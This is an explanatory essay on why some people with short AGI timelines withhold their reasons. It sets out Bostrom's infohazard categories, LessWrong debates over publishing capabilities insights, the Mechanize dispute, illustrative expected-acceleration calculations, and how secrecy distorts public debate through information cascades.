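# Withholding the reasons for short AI timelines

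## What is withheld when someone will not explain a short timeline

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is at least as good as skilled humans at essentially all cognitive work. The leading AI companies are trying to build it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, regards that effort as a threat to human survival. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) describes the companies' stated goal as AI "general enough to do anything a human can do". A person's *timeline* is their probability distribution over when AGI will arrive, and a *short timeline* puts much of that probability in the near future.

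Some people with short timelines will say when they expect AGI but not why. They fear that explaining their reasons would help somebody build it sooner, which would leave less time to learn how to make it safe. Most of the argument over this practice has taken place on LessWrong, a web forum whose users have long discussed the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI employee, has remarked there that people with short timelines tend to be evasive.

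A "short" timeline has no fixed length. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, recalls in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that someone at a conference in early 2017 spoke of a "short timelines bug" going around. A prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that human-level AGI would come in 5 to 15 years. In the first post of her Substack newsletter (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described the older dispute as being about whether the technology might arrive within a couple of decades. Kokotajlo summarized the case for timelines under ten years in 2021, and *AGI in sight* (2023) put a significant probability on less than five. A participant in the dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025) said their median was decades after talking with some colleagues and single-digit years after talking with others, though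 that forecast was for superintelligence.

A single year also gives only part of a timeline. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and several co-authors, has AGI arriving in 2027. Kokotajlo's median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, had already moved to 2028 before publication, according to Kokotajlo's comment on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* (2025). The scenario showed something closer to the mode, the most likely date. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen came nearer to stating a whole distribution in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), which gives a 3 to 10 percent chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years and another 40 to 45 percent over the 45 or so years after that, or roughly even odds within sixty years. Benson-Tilsen gave the figures reluctantly, complaining among other things that a bare probability "hides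 the useful models" behind it.

The secretive forecaster withholds those models. Forecasters usually sort them into two kinds. An *inside view* is a forecast reasoned from how something works, in this case how AGI would be built. An *outside view* is a forecast from base rates, trends or the record of similar cases. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, pointed out that the second term originally meant reference class forecasting, in which one collects similar past cases and counts how they turned out. People in the effective altruism movement had come to use it for trend extrapolation, analogy, deference to experts and much else, and Kokotajlo wanted them to name the method they were using instead. *Taboo "Outside View"* opens with someone else's argument that, because no one has seen an AGI takeoff, any attempt to understand one must rely on the outside view. Kokotajlo replied that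 this was backwards, since the outside view would work far better if there were past takeoffs to count.

The loose sense causes fewer problems for the question of secrecy. Base rates, analogies and polls of experts differ in other ways, but a person can use any of them without any idea how to build AGI. Extrapolating a trend is a less clear case.

### True information that helps someone do harm

People who withhold their reasons often call them *infohazards*, a term that comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help some agent to cause it. Bostrom distinguished several forms. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without details.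 For example, the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An *attention hazard* can arise even from published material, when someone points to one potent possibility among the many that an adversary would otherwise have to search through.

Bostrom's paper leaves out the harm that false information does. A *capabilities insight*, an idea about how to make AI systems more capable, is therefore not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense if it is wrong, however sincerely someone guards it. Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher, accepted this in 2023 when declining to discuss how future AGI would be built, on the grounds that all of Byrnes's opinions on the matter were either wrong or infohazards.

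The forecaster has to decide without knowing which. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, suggests in its summary of writing on the subject that people call an information hazard "potential" when they have no specific reason to expect harm, only some chance of it. An insight can also be hazardous even if the forecast based on it is false. "AGI will arrive within three years because technique X removes the last obstacle" contains a claim about X and a claim about the date. X might be a real improvement and still fall well short of AGI, in which case a company that read the forecast would still build better systems than before.

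### The date and the path

A forecaster can therefore separately disclose the date, the outside-view reasons for it, and the supposed path to AGI. Someone can publish the first two in full and withhold only the path.

People in MIRI's circle sometimes objected to any discussion of timelines, including dates. Taylor, who thought AGI would probably not come soon, reports being discouraged from writing a blog post that estimated when AI would arrive, on the ground that a real conversation about the topic among rationalists (the community around LessWrong) would bring AI sooner.

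When a reader of Taylor's post asked in 2021 whether anyone would defend this reasoning, Byrnes answered by dividing the question. To say "timelines are short" on LessWrong seemed to Byrnes pretty harmless. To say that timelines are short because the path to AGI is such-and-such could be a problem, and a person who held a view of that kind might hesitate to justify their timeline in public, then hesitate to raise the topic at all. Byrnes named two cases in which stating the path is especially troublesome:

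- The path is an obscure line of research.
- The path is well known but not widely accepted, and the writer adds new concrete evidence or good new arguments for it.

Where neither applies, Byrnes saw no real problem.

The obscure case depends on what Nonlinear's summary calls counterfactual rarity, meaning how many other people already have the information or will soon have it anyway. Few people are looking at an obscure line of research, so one post might noticeably increase their number. In the well-known case, everyone relevant has already heard the idea, but new evidence gives a company a reason to bet on it. Bostrom would go further than Byrnes and say that renewed discussion of a public idea can add to the danger just by making the idea more salient, even without new evidence. Nonlinear's summary gives the example of poisoning Tylenol capsules, which had long been feasible, but cases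 began to cluster once the method was publicized. The analogy with AI is loose. A poisoner needs only the suggestion, while a company deciding where to spend its research budget wants grounds for thinking the money will pay off, so Byrnes's demand for new evidence or arguments fits the company better.

### Five statements

Someone who reads "My median is 2031" learns what the speaker believes, but nothing about how to build anything. The one exception is when the date suggests that something has been shown to work. Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that something is possible can help others replicate it, and if a senior researcher at an AI company suddenly moved their median five years closer, a competitor might infer that some experiment had worked. That inference depends on the speaker having private results, which most people who post dates on forums don't have.

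A base-rate argument might count each year since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave artificial intelligence its name, as one failed attempt at AGI. Laplace's rule of succession says that after *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(*n* + 2). With 70 failures by 2026, that gives 1/72, or about 1.4 percent, for the coming year. The chance of at least one success in the next ten years is 1 − 71/81, or about 12 percent. Every step is open to dispute, including whether years are the right unit. But reading the argument wouldn't help anyone build a better AI system, so a forecaster who relies on arguments like this has no safety reason to hide them.

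*An extrapolation of computing trends.* Carl Shulman, who has written widely on AI forecasting, made this argument in an interview that Benson-Tilsen quotes. Nobody knows how much computation AGI requires. Suppose a forecaster spreads probability evenly over the possible orders of magnitude, with 5 percent on each. If the computation that developers use rises by one order of magnitude every eight years, the chance of AGI is about 0.6 percent a year. If it rises four times as fast, the chance is 2.5 percent a year. (The percentages are only an illustration, but the fourfold speed-up is Shulman's.) Shulman concluded that the risk per year is unusually high now because developers are moving through the possible amounts so quickly. The argument involves no algorithm, and its inputs are public figures on spending and chips. It does assume that computation is the right thing to measure, and a reader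 who takes that assumption seriously is closer to the next statement.

One reason a person might withhold is the scaling hypothesis, the claim that known methods given more computation and data are enough, or nearly enough, for AGI. In 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that wrote passable paragraphs, the hypothesis was known but not widely accepted, and few companies were prepared to stake large sums on making such models much bigger. By Byrnes's test, stating the hypothesis then was mostly harmless, but stating it with new measurements was not. By 2021 Byrnes thought it was too late for secrecy to matter, because a company leader who hadn't been persuaded by GPT-2, its far larger successor GPT-3 and everything written about them was unlikely to change course over one more LessWrong post. Others in the thread disagreed, and thought that forum discussion had already had some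 influence on scaling research. In 2026 the hypothesis is no secret by anybody's standard, so someone who won't explain a short timeline because the explanation is "scaling" is withholding what is already common knowledge. Researchers still dispute whether the hypothesis is true, but the companies able to act on it have been doing so for years.

The change between 2019 and 2026 shows that the result of Byrnes's test depends on when a statement is made and to whom. A hazardous statement can become commonplace in a few years, so a forecaster who decided in 2019 to stay silent would have needed to revisit that decision.

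The statement *"Combine technique X with technique Y"* consists entirely of the path. A commenter in the 2021 thread gave a harmless example from around 2014. A song plotted by frequency is basically an image, so methods already built for images, such as copying the style of one picture onto another, might do interesting things to music. The first similar paper that the commenter knew of came out in 2018. Such an idea fits in one sentence, and a competent engineer could start testing it the same week. If X and Y were ingredients of AGI and few people had thought of combining them, this would be the clearest case of Byrnes's obscure line of research. Of the five statements, this is the only one where the case for silence doesn't depend on the year or on accompanying evidence, though it still depends on the combination working.

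### Other reasons for the same silence

Some people decline to explain their timelines for reasons unrelated to speeding up AGI, and outsiders can't easily tell the reason from the refusal alone.

An employee of an AI company may know why AGI looks close and have signed an agreement not to tell. Bostrom treats the employer's worry as an *intellectual property hazard*, the risk that another firm obtains a company's knowledge and so weakens its competitive position. A forecaster worried about danger might withhold the same technique, but the employer is guarding against a commercial loss, and the employee can speak once the employer permits it, whether or not the danger has passed. Trade secrecy can also work against safety. Daniel Tan, who writes a running series of short notes on LessWrong, suggested on May 27, 2026 that AI companies probably keep an "internal warehouse" of research on alignment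 (making AI systems act as intended) that they can never publish because it is too close to their secrets about capabilities. In Taylor's account, contracts and caution were also separate. MIRI had pressed members to sign a non-disclosure agreement years earlier, during a legal dispute. Nobody pressed Taylor to sign one, and those who advised against blogging about dates relied on persuasion.

Embarrassment is another motive. Bostrom describes a *signaling hazard* in fields that attract crackpots, where serious academics stay away because working on the topic might make them look flaky. In 2015, a scientist who privately expected AGI within ten years had good reason not to tell colleagues. Someone with this motive usually has more to lose from stating the date than from explaining it, since a careful argument offers some protection against looking like a crank.

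The fear of giving away a method is most easily confused with the worry that a famous person's date could itself start a race. Byrnes raised this worry as a qualification to the view that dates are harmless. A well-known AI scientist or politician who published a prominent article saying that a focused project could build AGI today would have to consider whether they were contributing to a worldwide sprint. The harm would come from the author's standing and the size of the audience, even if the article contained no technical ideas. Preventing it would require the opposite discretion, which is to keep the date out of the newspapers, while a technical argument on a little-read page would do no comparable damage. An unknown forecaster on LessWrong therefore cannot use this worry to justify giving a date and hiding the reasons.

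## The argument that publishing the reasons speeds up AI

In 2019 Vaniver, a LessWrong administrator who then worked at MIRI but was speaking personally, gave a brief argument for keeping the path to AGI private. Suppose someone has short timelines because technologies X and Y might fit together neatly. Announcing this makes an early AGI more likely, because a reader may combine them. Vaniver compared this to openly discussing whether nuclear weapons were possible, a technical question on which some scientists might have had private information, including intuitions from their own work. Vaniver thought it sensible to keep such discussion secret.

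The argument has five premises:

1. The insight is correct.
2. Developers who could use it either lack it or doubt it.
3. Some of those developers would read the explanation and act on it.
4. The time lost would matter for safety.
5. That loss would outweigh what people gain from open discussion.

A forecaster who rejects any one of these claims no longer has this reason to stay silent. Most of the disagreement, though, is over how likely each claim is to be true.

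### Being right about the path

As evidence that a person can be right early, Vaniver cites their own 2014 idea about music, mentioned above, which came about four years before any similar paper Vaniver knew of. Vaniver did not rely heavily on the example. The idea may have been bad, or reading it may not have been enough to make anyone act on it. Companies with large music libraries also wanted to stay on good terms with music producers, so there may have been unusually little research in that area. If so, the four-year gap came from a lack of interest, and a blog post in 2014 might not have shortened it.

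Someone replying to Vaniver in 2019 said that predicting how AI will reach human level is extremely hard, so most insights about it are wrong, and doubted that safety researchers are any better at it than thoughtful machine learning researchers. Vaniver agreed that the less likely an insight is to be right, the less harm there is in publishing it. Vaniver also admitted that secrecy has a drawback, because other people may already have tried to combine X and Y and found that it doesn't work, but thought private discussion could bring out such facts nearly as well as public discussion.

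A commenter in the 2021 thread objected that a person would need very precise knowledge of the path to AGI to say "timelines are short because the path to AGI is such-and-such", and that it isn't plausible that many people have that knowledge. The commenter allowed an exception if timelines are so short that others will soon find the same path anyway, but in that case silence gains very little.

This objection works well against someone who claims to know everything needed to build AGI, but less well against someone who knows only one part. The AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed calling an idea infohazardous only if, among other conditions, there is strong evidence that it works on real systems at scale. Byrnes disagreed and asked readers to imagine a world with modern aircraft but no rockets. Inventing rocket fuel there would be important progress toward a rocket, even though it would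 not improve any airplane. Byrnes considers theoretical neuroscience the most infohazardous AI work in the world for the same reason, because a full understanding of the brain would be a recipe for powerful AI, even though one piece of it may do nothing impressive. But such a piece brings AGI closer only if other people supply the rest, so it is uncertain how much publishing it would speed up AGI, even when the piece is correct.

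### Developers who lack the insight or doubt it

A published idea can remain unpopular for years among the people best able to use it. OpenAI released its paper on GPT-3 on May 28, 2020. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (Gwern, 2022) describes the response as "no fanfare and much scoffing" at the waste of training a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on benchmarks. Changing those readers' minds would have given them something valuable, even though the paper was already public. After ChatGPT's release, one opponent of AI development wrote that it had been very unethical to risk convincing more people of the scaling hypothesis while most companies still doubted it, but that holding back became pointless once ChatGPT had convinced those companies.

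The episode also supports the opposite conclusion, because the GPT-3 paper contained far more evidence than any forum post and many researchers were still unimpressed. That fits Byrnes's doubt that one more post would sway them. When a commenter in 2021 said of scaling that the horse had left the barn, another replied that there could be more than one horse. That is a fair point, but only about unpublished ideas.

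### Readers who would act on it

The most direct testimony that talk about timelines has sped up AI comes from a commenter in the same 2021 thread, apparently Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. He thought discussion of short timelines had some effect on research into scaling laws, the measured patterns in how models improve as developers add parameters, data and computation. He also thought this research had some effect on OpenAI's decision to scale its models aggressively, and that the decision sped up progress by "a decent amount". He described the discussion itself as having "not a huge effect". He had come to believe that many important people in AI read LessWrong, and he thought new posts could still have a similar influence in 2021. He nevertheless judged that public discussion had done more good than harm, though he said it wouldn't be crazy to conclude the opposite.

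There appears to be no independent evidence for this claim. Habryka named no researcher who had taken up scaling because of a forum discussion. Anthropic, which several of the scaling-laws researchers later founded, has written that the team made the idea precise in 2019 and led the effort to train GPT-3, which was justified in part by the team's own results. Its account doesn't mention forum discussion, although a short company history might well leave out such an influence. Habryka is well placed to know who reads LessWrong and has no obvious motive to exaggerate the harm it does. But his claim depends on two linked influences, each of unknown size, so it shows little more than that the mechanism is plausible.

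The risk also depends on who is speaking. Byrnes has argued that if AGI requires a new paradigm, someone has probably already proposed it without success. A random person who says "I think the paradigm shift is X" is probably not creating an infohazard, even if they are right, because such claims are common and nobody listens to them. A prominent scientist giving a keynote at a major conference might create one, as might someone who controls research funding or publishes ready-to-run code.

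Readers can also act on a forecast published without its reasons. Vaniver's example is the Space Shuttle, which the US government justified as a way to save money although the figures obviously didn't add up. Soviet planners assumed that the Americans were being rational and must have a secret use for it, so they built a copy to be ready. Vaniver thought that if such a use had existed, the Soviets could probably have found it by asking what the Americans knew that they didn't. But there was no such use, so they spent money on a false inference. A rival who takes a secretive forecaster very seriously might likewise start looking for a path to AI that the forecaster only imagined.

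### What the lost time is worth

Some safety work has to wait until developers have powerful AI algorithms. *Endgame safety for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) gives the example of checking each line of an AGI's source code for the consequences of a bug. Byrnes argues that this is no reason to reach that stage sooner, because bringing it forward by some number of years is basically equivalent to having all the alignment researchers hibernate for that long. Without the speedup, they could spend those years on problems that are already open, and then do the late work as well.

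Kaj Sotala and Rohin Shah have argued, to the contrary, that an earlier AGI could be safer, partly because of *compute overhang*. If AGI arrives late, a large stock of fast hardware will already be available to run it, and its abilities may jump suddenly. If it arrives early, hardware will limit it for a while, and researchers will have longer to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. Shah complained that Byrnes's description of hibernating researchers misrepresented this position, and Byrnes edited the post. Byrnes still rejected the argument because it relies on guessing which obstacles developers will hit and in what order, and because Byrnes believed the world already had more than enough computing power for a fast jump once somebody knew how to build AGI.

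Neither side has shown the other to be wrong, and a forecaster who accepts the overhang argument has no reason to hide anything on these grounds. Another writer doubted the value of extra time because it helps only if people use it well, and visible advances in AI have so far been one of the main things that made policy progress possible.

### Waiting for someone else to publish

Secrecy also hinders debate and safety research. One LessWrong user, Lone Pine, told Byrnes that people cannot solve an engineering problem if they aren't allowed to talk about it freely. Byrnes answered with a hypothetical case in which Secret Knowledge X is correct and a key ingredient of AGI, and sharing it would enable another researcher to work out Alignment Idea Y. Byrnes would still keep quiet, because somebody will publish X sooner or later. The other researcher can work out Y then, and there are plenty of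 other useful things to do in the meantime. If an AI company such as DeepMind discovers X and keeps it secret, its own safety team can work out Y, and the company can go more slowly because its competitors don't have X. Waiting does even less harm if X turns out to be wrong.

Byrnes's reply is a good answer for a researcher choosing among several projects, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to believe a forecast. If a forecaster expects AGI in three years because of X, and the public learns about X only when a company announces it, that is too late to help anyone prepare. The reply is also in tension with the fear that publishing X would speed up AI, because the more certain it is that someone will publish X soon, the less difference publishing it now would make.

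Byrnes decides case by case whether to publish an idea or hold it back, and finds this "super annoying and stressful". A critic urged people to stop worrying about whether their actions would shorten timelines and to ask only how they could reduce the risk from AI. Byrnes objected that some actions shorten timelines a lot for a tiny benefit, while others shorten them only a little for a large benefit, and that nobody can tell which is which without considering each one.

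### Leake's call to stop publishing

Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, took the argument much further in 2024. Leake wanted people to stop publishing ideas and research about AI, including most research meant to make it safe. Leake thought work should be published only if it helps alignment more than capabilities, and that very little work does. More people work on capabilities, with far more money, so Leake expected them to get more use out of almost anything that safety researchers release. Leake also rejected the excuse that an idea is already public, writing that if a ship has 85 percent sailed, nobody should bring it up to 87 percent. Because there was no good system for sharing research privately, Leake suggested that people keep it to themselves.

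The main replies disputed different premises. One commenter argued that nobody can think about aligning AI without thinking about AI, and that a civilization's best people can't do their best thinking in "paranoid secrecy". Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, said Leake underestimated how hard it is to come up with an idea that helps capabilities a lot and to convince anyone of it. Gao argued that every researcher already has a plan for AGI and is busy promoting it. High-level ideas are plentiful, in Gao's view, so the valuable knowledge is which of them are correct, and finding that out normally takes experiments.

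Ryan Greenblatt replied that more than ten times as many people seemed to be working on capabilities as on safety. If the two groups were equally able, moving every safety researcher to capabilities full time would speed up that work by less than 10 percent. He compared this with a hypothetical 50 percent slowdown in safety research if they all stopped publishing. Another commenter objected that a few safety ideas have had an outsized effect, and named reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers and that helped turn text predictors into a popular product. Greenblatt doubted the example, but accepted that his calculation would fail if safety research produced advances much more useful to companies than their own.

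Greenblatt's estimate is rough, but if the whole output of safety researchers can add only a few percent to AI progress, one person's reasons for expecting AGI in 2030 will usually add far less. Leake told commenters that the post was meant to make people weigh the effects of publishing, which many weren't doing at all. Asking people to weigh those effects is much easier to defend than a general ban on publishing.

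### Forecasters who became builders

A dispute in 2025 offers a partial test of whether people use forecasting knowledge to speed up AI. Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI, a research organization whose launch announcement said it was working to improve forecasts of AI that would affect society as much as the industrial revolution did. Besiroglu and two colleagues from Epoch, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, launched the startup Mechanize to build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data for AI systems, with the aim of automating the entire economy. Holly Elmore, the executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, replied "You are a traitor" to Besiroglu's announcement, Fortune reported.

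One critic called the move "a massive burning of the commons". The critic argued that people need to be able to talk freely to forecasters, and won't if the forecasters may leave to profit from what they have heard. Others suspected that Mechanize would use evaluations built at Epoch. But when a commenter pressed the critic to say what information the founders had misused, the critic replied only that they were recklessly accelerating AI.

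An Epoch employee replied that people will use what they learn for the purposes they think best, and that an organization that hired only committed safety advocates would become an intellectual bubble. Another commenter asked whether people who left OpenAI over safety should use their experience only in ways OpenAI would approve of. Jaime Sevilla, who heads Epoch, noted that the scenario *AI 2027* relies heavily on Epoch's work, so people who want to warn the public use the same research. The founders, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that their critics had no standard argument for them to respond to.

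The case shows that people who study AI progress professionally sometimes go on to build AI. It is poor evidence for hiding the reasons behind a short timeline, since Erdil and Besiroglu expected AGI in about 2045 or later. They had also spent years on the subject rather than picking up an insight from a forum, so no rule about public posts would have stopped them. Mechanize announced what it thought was holding AI back, including unreliability and trouble carrying out long plans, and how it proposed to fix these problems. A cautious forecaster might have withheld that kind of diagnosis. If anything, the case is a warning about private sharing, which Vaniver favored, because a trusted colleague may change their mind or may never have shared the worry.

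### How much sooner?

A simple formula helps in comparing cases:

expected acceleration = P(the insight is correct) × P(a capable reader acts on it who otherwise would not) × months gained

The following numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the quantities. Suppose an unknown forecaster posts a speculative idea that has a 10 percent chance of being correct and a 2 percent chance of persuading a capable reader to act on it. If both happen, it saves a developer 12 months. The expected acceleration is 0.1 × 0.02 × 12 = 0.024 months, or about 0.7 days. Now suppose a respected researcher posts an idea with good experimental support, and the two probabilities are 50 and 20 percent. The expected acceleration is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 12 = 1.2 months, fifty times as much. Leake's point that small effects count applies to the first case, because a hundred such posts would speed up AI by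 about ten weeks if their effects added up.

A short timeline tends to shrink the last term. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in three years through some insight, and expects developers to need two years to build it after finding that insight. The forecaster must therefore expect somebody else to find the insight within a year, so publishing it today can bring AGI forward by at most a year. If the forecaster instead expected AGI in fifteen years by the same route, with the same two years of building, publishing could bring it forward by as much as thirteen. With the same probabilities as in the first case, the expected acceleration rises from 0.7 days to more than nine. Forecasters with long timelines therefore have more reason to worry about publishing, although those with short timelines are usually the ones who keep quiet.

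Two things weaken this result. A month is a larger share of three years than of fifteen, so each month lost may do more damage when little time remains. The forecaster may also be wrong about the date. If they give an 80 percent chance to three years and a 20 percent chance to fifteen, publishing could bring AGI forward by at most 40.8 months on average (0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 156). The expected acceleration is then about two and a half days, and roughly three quarters of it comes from the 20 percent chance that AGI is fifteen years away.

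## What secrecy costs public debate, and whether undisclosed reasons can be believed

The formula for expected acceleration leaves out the people who would have learned from the post. They cannot check the argument, but they still have to decide how much to believe the predicted date.

In July 2019 Jessica Taylor published "The AI Timelines Scam" on LessWrong. She described an unnamed AI organization that said AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, and that it was keeping many of its reasons secret because they would help people build AGI sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this a really good lie, one "that can't be disproven." Taylor found the response refreshing because she thought the colleague had gone straight to the most likely explanation.

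Outsiders can test the forecast even though they can't test the secret reasons behind it. If 2039 passes without AGI, the forecast will look bad whatever the reasons were.

Taylor's own case rested on incentives. People raise more money when they promise results soon. Henry Markram predicted in 2009 that the Human Brain Project would simulate a human brain by 2019, and the European Union gave the project 1.3 billion euros, though many observers considered it a failure by 2013. Japan's government spent about $400 million on the Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982 and also failed. Taylor also thought AI researchers punished critics, and cited the recent hostile replies on Twitter to Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had long argued that deep learning could not reason. But one of the people she quoted, the AI professor Zachary Lipton, wrote in to say that he had not been defending short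 timelines and was considerably more skeptical about near-term AGI than Marcus was.

Scott Alexander, author of the blog Slate Star Codex, objected to the word "scam". He expected Taylor would be offended if he called her a liar and then explained that he only meant she had unconscious biases like everybody else. He said most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, so businesses' optimism had little bearing on whether they were right. He also thought Taylor could have written an equally compelling essay "proving" a bias toward long timelines. Another commenter answered that nonprofits and academics have even more reason than businesses to call a technology dangerous, because the danger makes their advice more valuable.

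People's incentives can suggest which way their estimates lean, but not how far, and the truth may be even further in that direction. In 2025 someone from the original thread admitted having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical and economic impact. Whatever their motives, the boosters had been right in 2019 that people underrated AI. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* makes a related argument from AI companies' revenue, which would have to grow much more slowly for very long timelines to be right. It acknowledges that some expert surveys still put a transformative economic impact many decades away.

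The concession counts against Taylor's suggestion that the enthusiasm was mostly hype, and Marcus's technical criticisms, which she relied on, have also held up poorly. It does much less to justify the organization's secrecy, because nobody has published the secret reasons for others to compare with what happened, and people can be right about the direction of a technology for bad reasons.

### What other people lose

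Vaniver's case of technologies X and Y came from the thread under Taylor's essay. One reply to it listed four costs of having little good public discussion of timelines:

- Safety researchers are more likely to be wrong, and so to do less relevant work, because nobody outside has criticized their reasoning.
- People waste effort working out the same arguments again and guessing whom to trust.
- It is harder to build common knowledge, meaning things that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. People need it to coordinate.
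- Outsiders, including other AI researchers, take the field of AI safety less seriously.

Private discussion would reduce the first two costs for people included in it, but it would not reduce the fourth. The commenter also compared the situation to a choice about two decades earlier, when people could have kept quiet about recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) for fear of giving researchers the idea. The commenter thought publishing had clearly been right, but this is hard to check because AI developers read the same arguments as safety researchers.

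Kaj Sotala's complaint in December 2024 shows how this secrecy affects a reader. He saw many people on LessWrong give timelines of five years or less, often with arguments like "I'm not going to explain but I've thought about this a lot". Others cited the beliefs of people at AI companies, or said that short timelines felt intuitive given recent progress. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the estimated time until a 50% chance of AGI was either 23 or 92 years, depending on how the question was worded. Sotala asked for the strongest arguments that AGI was close.

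One commenter explained a short timeline without giving away any secret technique. The commenter extrapolated scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, and estimated a 50 percent chance that models would reach its ceiling by the end of 2025. The commenter then listed what would still separate such a model from one that could speed up AI research fivefold, including longer tasks, larger codebases and worse feedback, and thought developers might plausibly close those gaps by the end of 2028. Another reader pointed out a possible bias in this method. Companies improve fastest at what they can measure, and the gaps are by definition things nobody measures well, so progress on benchmarks probably overstates progress on the gaps. A third objected that RE-Bench doesn't test the invention of new paradigms. These objections didn't settle the date, but they showed the commenter where the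 argument was weak. Readers couldn't have raised them if the commenter had only said "I've thought about this a lot".

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that people should publish evaluations of AI systems and discuss the systems' strengths and weaknesses, even though this might attract investment. He reasoned that developers who underestimate their systems take too few precautions, and that governments respond to evidence of dangerous abilities. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from speeding up AI development.

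Part of his reasoning is that early progress uses up easy improvements that developers would otherwise make later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day now, through better language model agents, would slow later progress by half a day. He also guessed that a day is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, because researchers can study the dangerous systems themselves. On those figures, the half day gained later makes up for the day lost now. He acknowledged that the later slowdown could be anywhere from nothing to 0.9 of a day.

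Christiano also doubted that keeping ideas quiet delays them much. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people independently discovered chain of thought, which is having a model write out intermediate steps. He acknowledged that he had a stake in the question, because he had helped start the evaluation team whose work he wanted published. His argument mainly concerns measurements of existing systems, so it supports publishing an extrapolation like the one Sotala received, but gives much less support to publishing an untried recipe for AGI.

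### Whose opinions reach the public

Secrecy may also distort the range of views people see. Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people who expect AGI in less than 15 years often don't say so in public, or are evasive about their arguments because they fear infohazards. Short timelines also carry more stigma. Someone who counts public opinions will therefore overestimate how common long timelines are. If 40 of 100 forecasters have short timelines and half of those keep quiet while everyone else speaks, the public sees 20 short timelines out of 80, or 25 percent instead of 40.

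Alexander had already given a reason for caution in his reply to Taylor. He had often heard people with short timelines say that they couldn't speak openly and that listeners should adjust for this, but he thought people on every side of an issue naturally feel silenced by the other side. Taylor accepted that pressure toward mainstream opinion was real, and said one could weigh it along with the other distortions.

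Kokotajlo's argument is better than a general complaint about silencing because it includes a specific mechanism, but that mechanism also applies to long timelines. A forecaster who thinks AGI is far off because current methods lack some ingredient may hide the ingredient for the same reason. And by the time Sotala wrote, people on LessWrong were freely stating short timelines but leaving out their reasoning, so a reader there would have underestimated the number of arguments for short timelines, not the number of people who held them.

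Kokotajlo thought the missing views contributed to an *information cascade*. In a cascade, people decide one after another, seeing earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them, and reasonably follow those decisions over their own evidence. Suppose an urn holds either two red balls and one blue, or two blue and one red. People take turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back and announcing which urn they think it is. If the first two say "mostly red", the third should say so too, even after drawing a blue ball, because two red draws outweigh one blue. Everyone later in the line is in the same position, so their draws never affect the result. With a long line, the group settles on the wrong urn one time in five. If people showed each other the balls they drew, they would almost always get it right.

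Someone who gives a date without reasons is like a participant in the cascade experiment who announces a guess without showing the ball they drew. Kokotajlo's evidence for a cascade toward long timelines was a poll of his readers. Their own models gave earlier dates than the views they reached after taking other people's views into account. He called this weak evidence, and it is, because people who defer to better-informed forecasters would show the same pattern.

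Cascades can also run toward short timelines. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that most stated timelines came from the same ten or so people, but that listeners treated each one as a separate opinion. Evan Gaensbauer replied that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told him AI would soon reach some milestone. They had heard it from smart people they trusted, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but what Gaensbauer heard was still much weaker evidence than a dozen separate opinions would have been.

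In *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke (2023) surveyed 91 forum users about whose views they relied on. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on timelines for the funder Open Philanthropy. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. Anyone could answer the survey, and people may like to say they think for themselves, so it probably understates how much they defer. Clarke also suspected that some of the people named less often deferred to those named more often.

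### How far a listener should move

One commenter replied to Taylor with the example of an imaginary researcher, Alice, who has learned something dangerous. If people would have to understand the secret to see why it is dangerous, Alice can't explain her silence without revealing it. Outsiders may then assume that she is lying or deceiving herself to gain status. The commenter, who had no connection with MIRI, thought this would punish Alice for knowing something, and that pressure to justify herself might make her research worse.

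Taylor answered that Alice could still argue from history or hypothetical cases, and that if she wouldn't even do that, she was unlikely to be right and her reputation should suffer accordingly. The commenter has a fair complaint about how people treat Alice, but listeners still need some way to tell her from someone who is mistaken.

Suppose a listener gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving within ten years, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A forecaster then claims to have secret reasons for expecting it. The listener's new odds are the old odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the chance of hearing this claim if AGI is coming within ten years divided by the chance of hearing it if it isn't. The numbers below are only illustrations.

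| What the listener hears | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim the speaker would make either way | 1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| A claim from a speaker with a modest record | 1.5 | 0.375 | 27% |
| A claim from a speaker with an excellent record | 5 | 1.25 | 56% |
| Three independent claims, each with ratio 2 | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 2 | 67% |
| Three claims that all repeat one source with ratio 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 33% |

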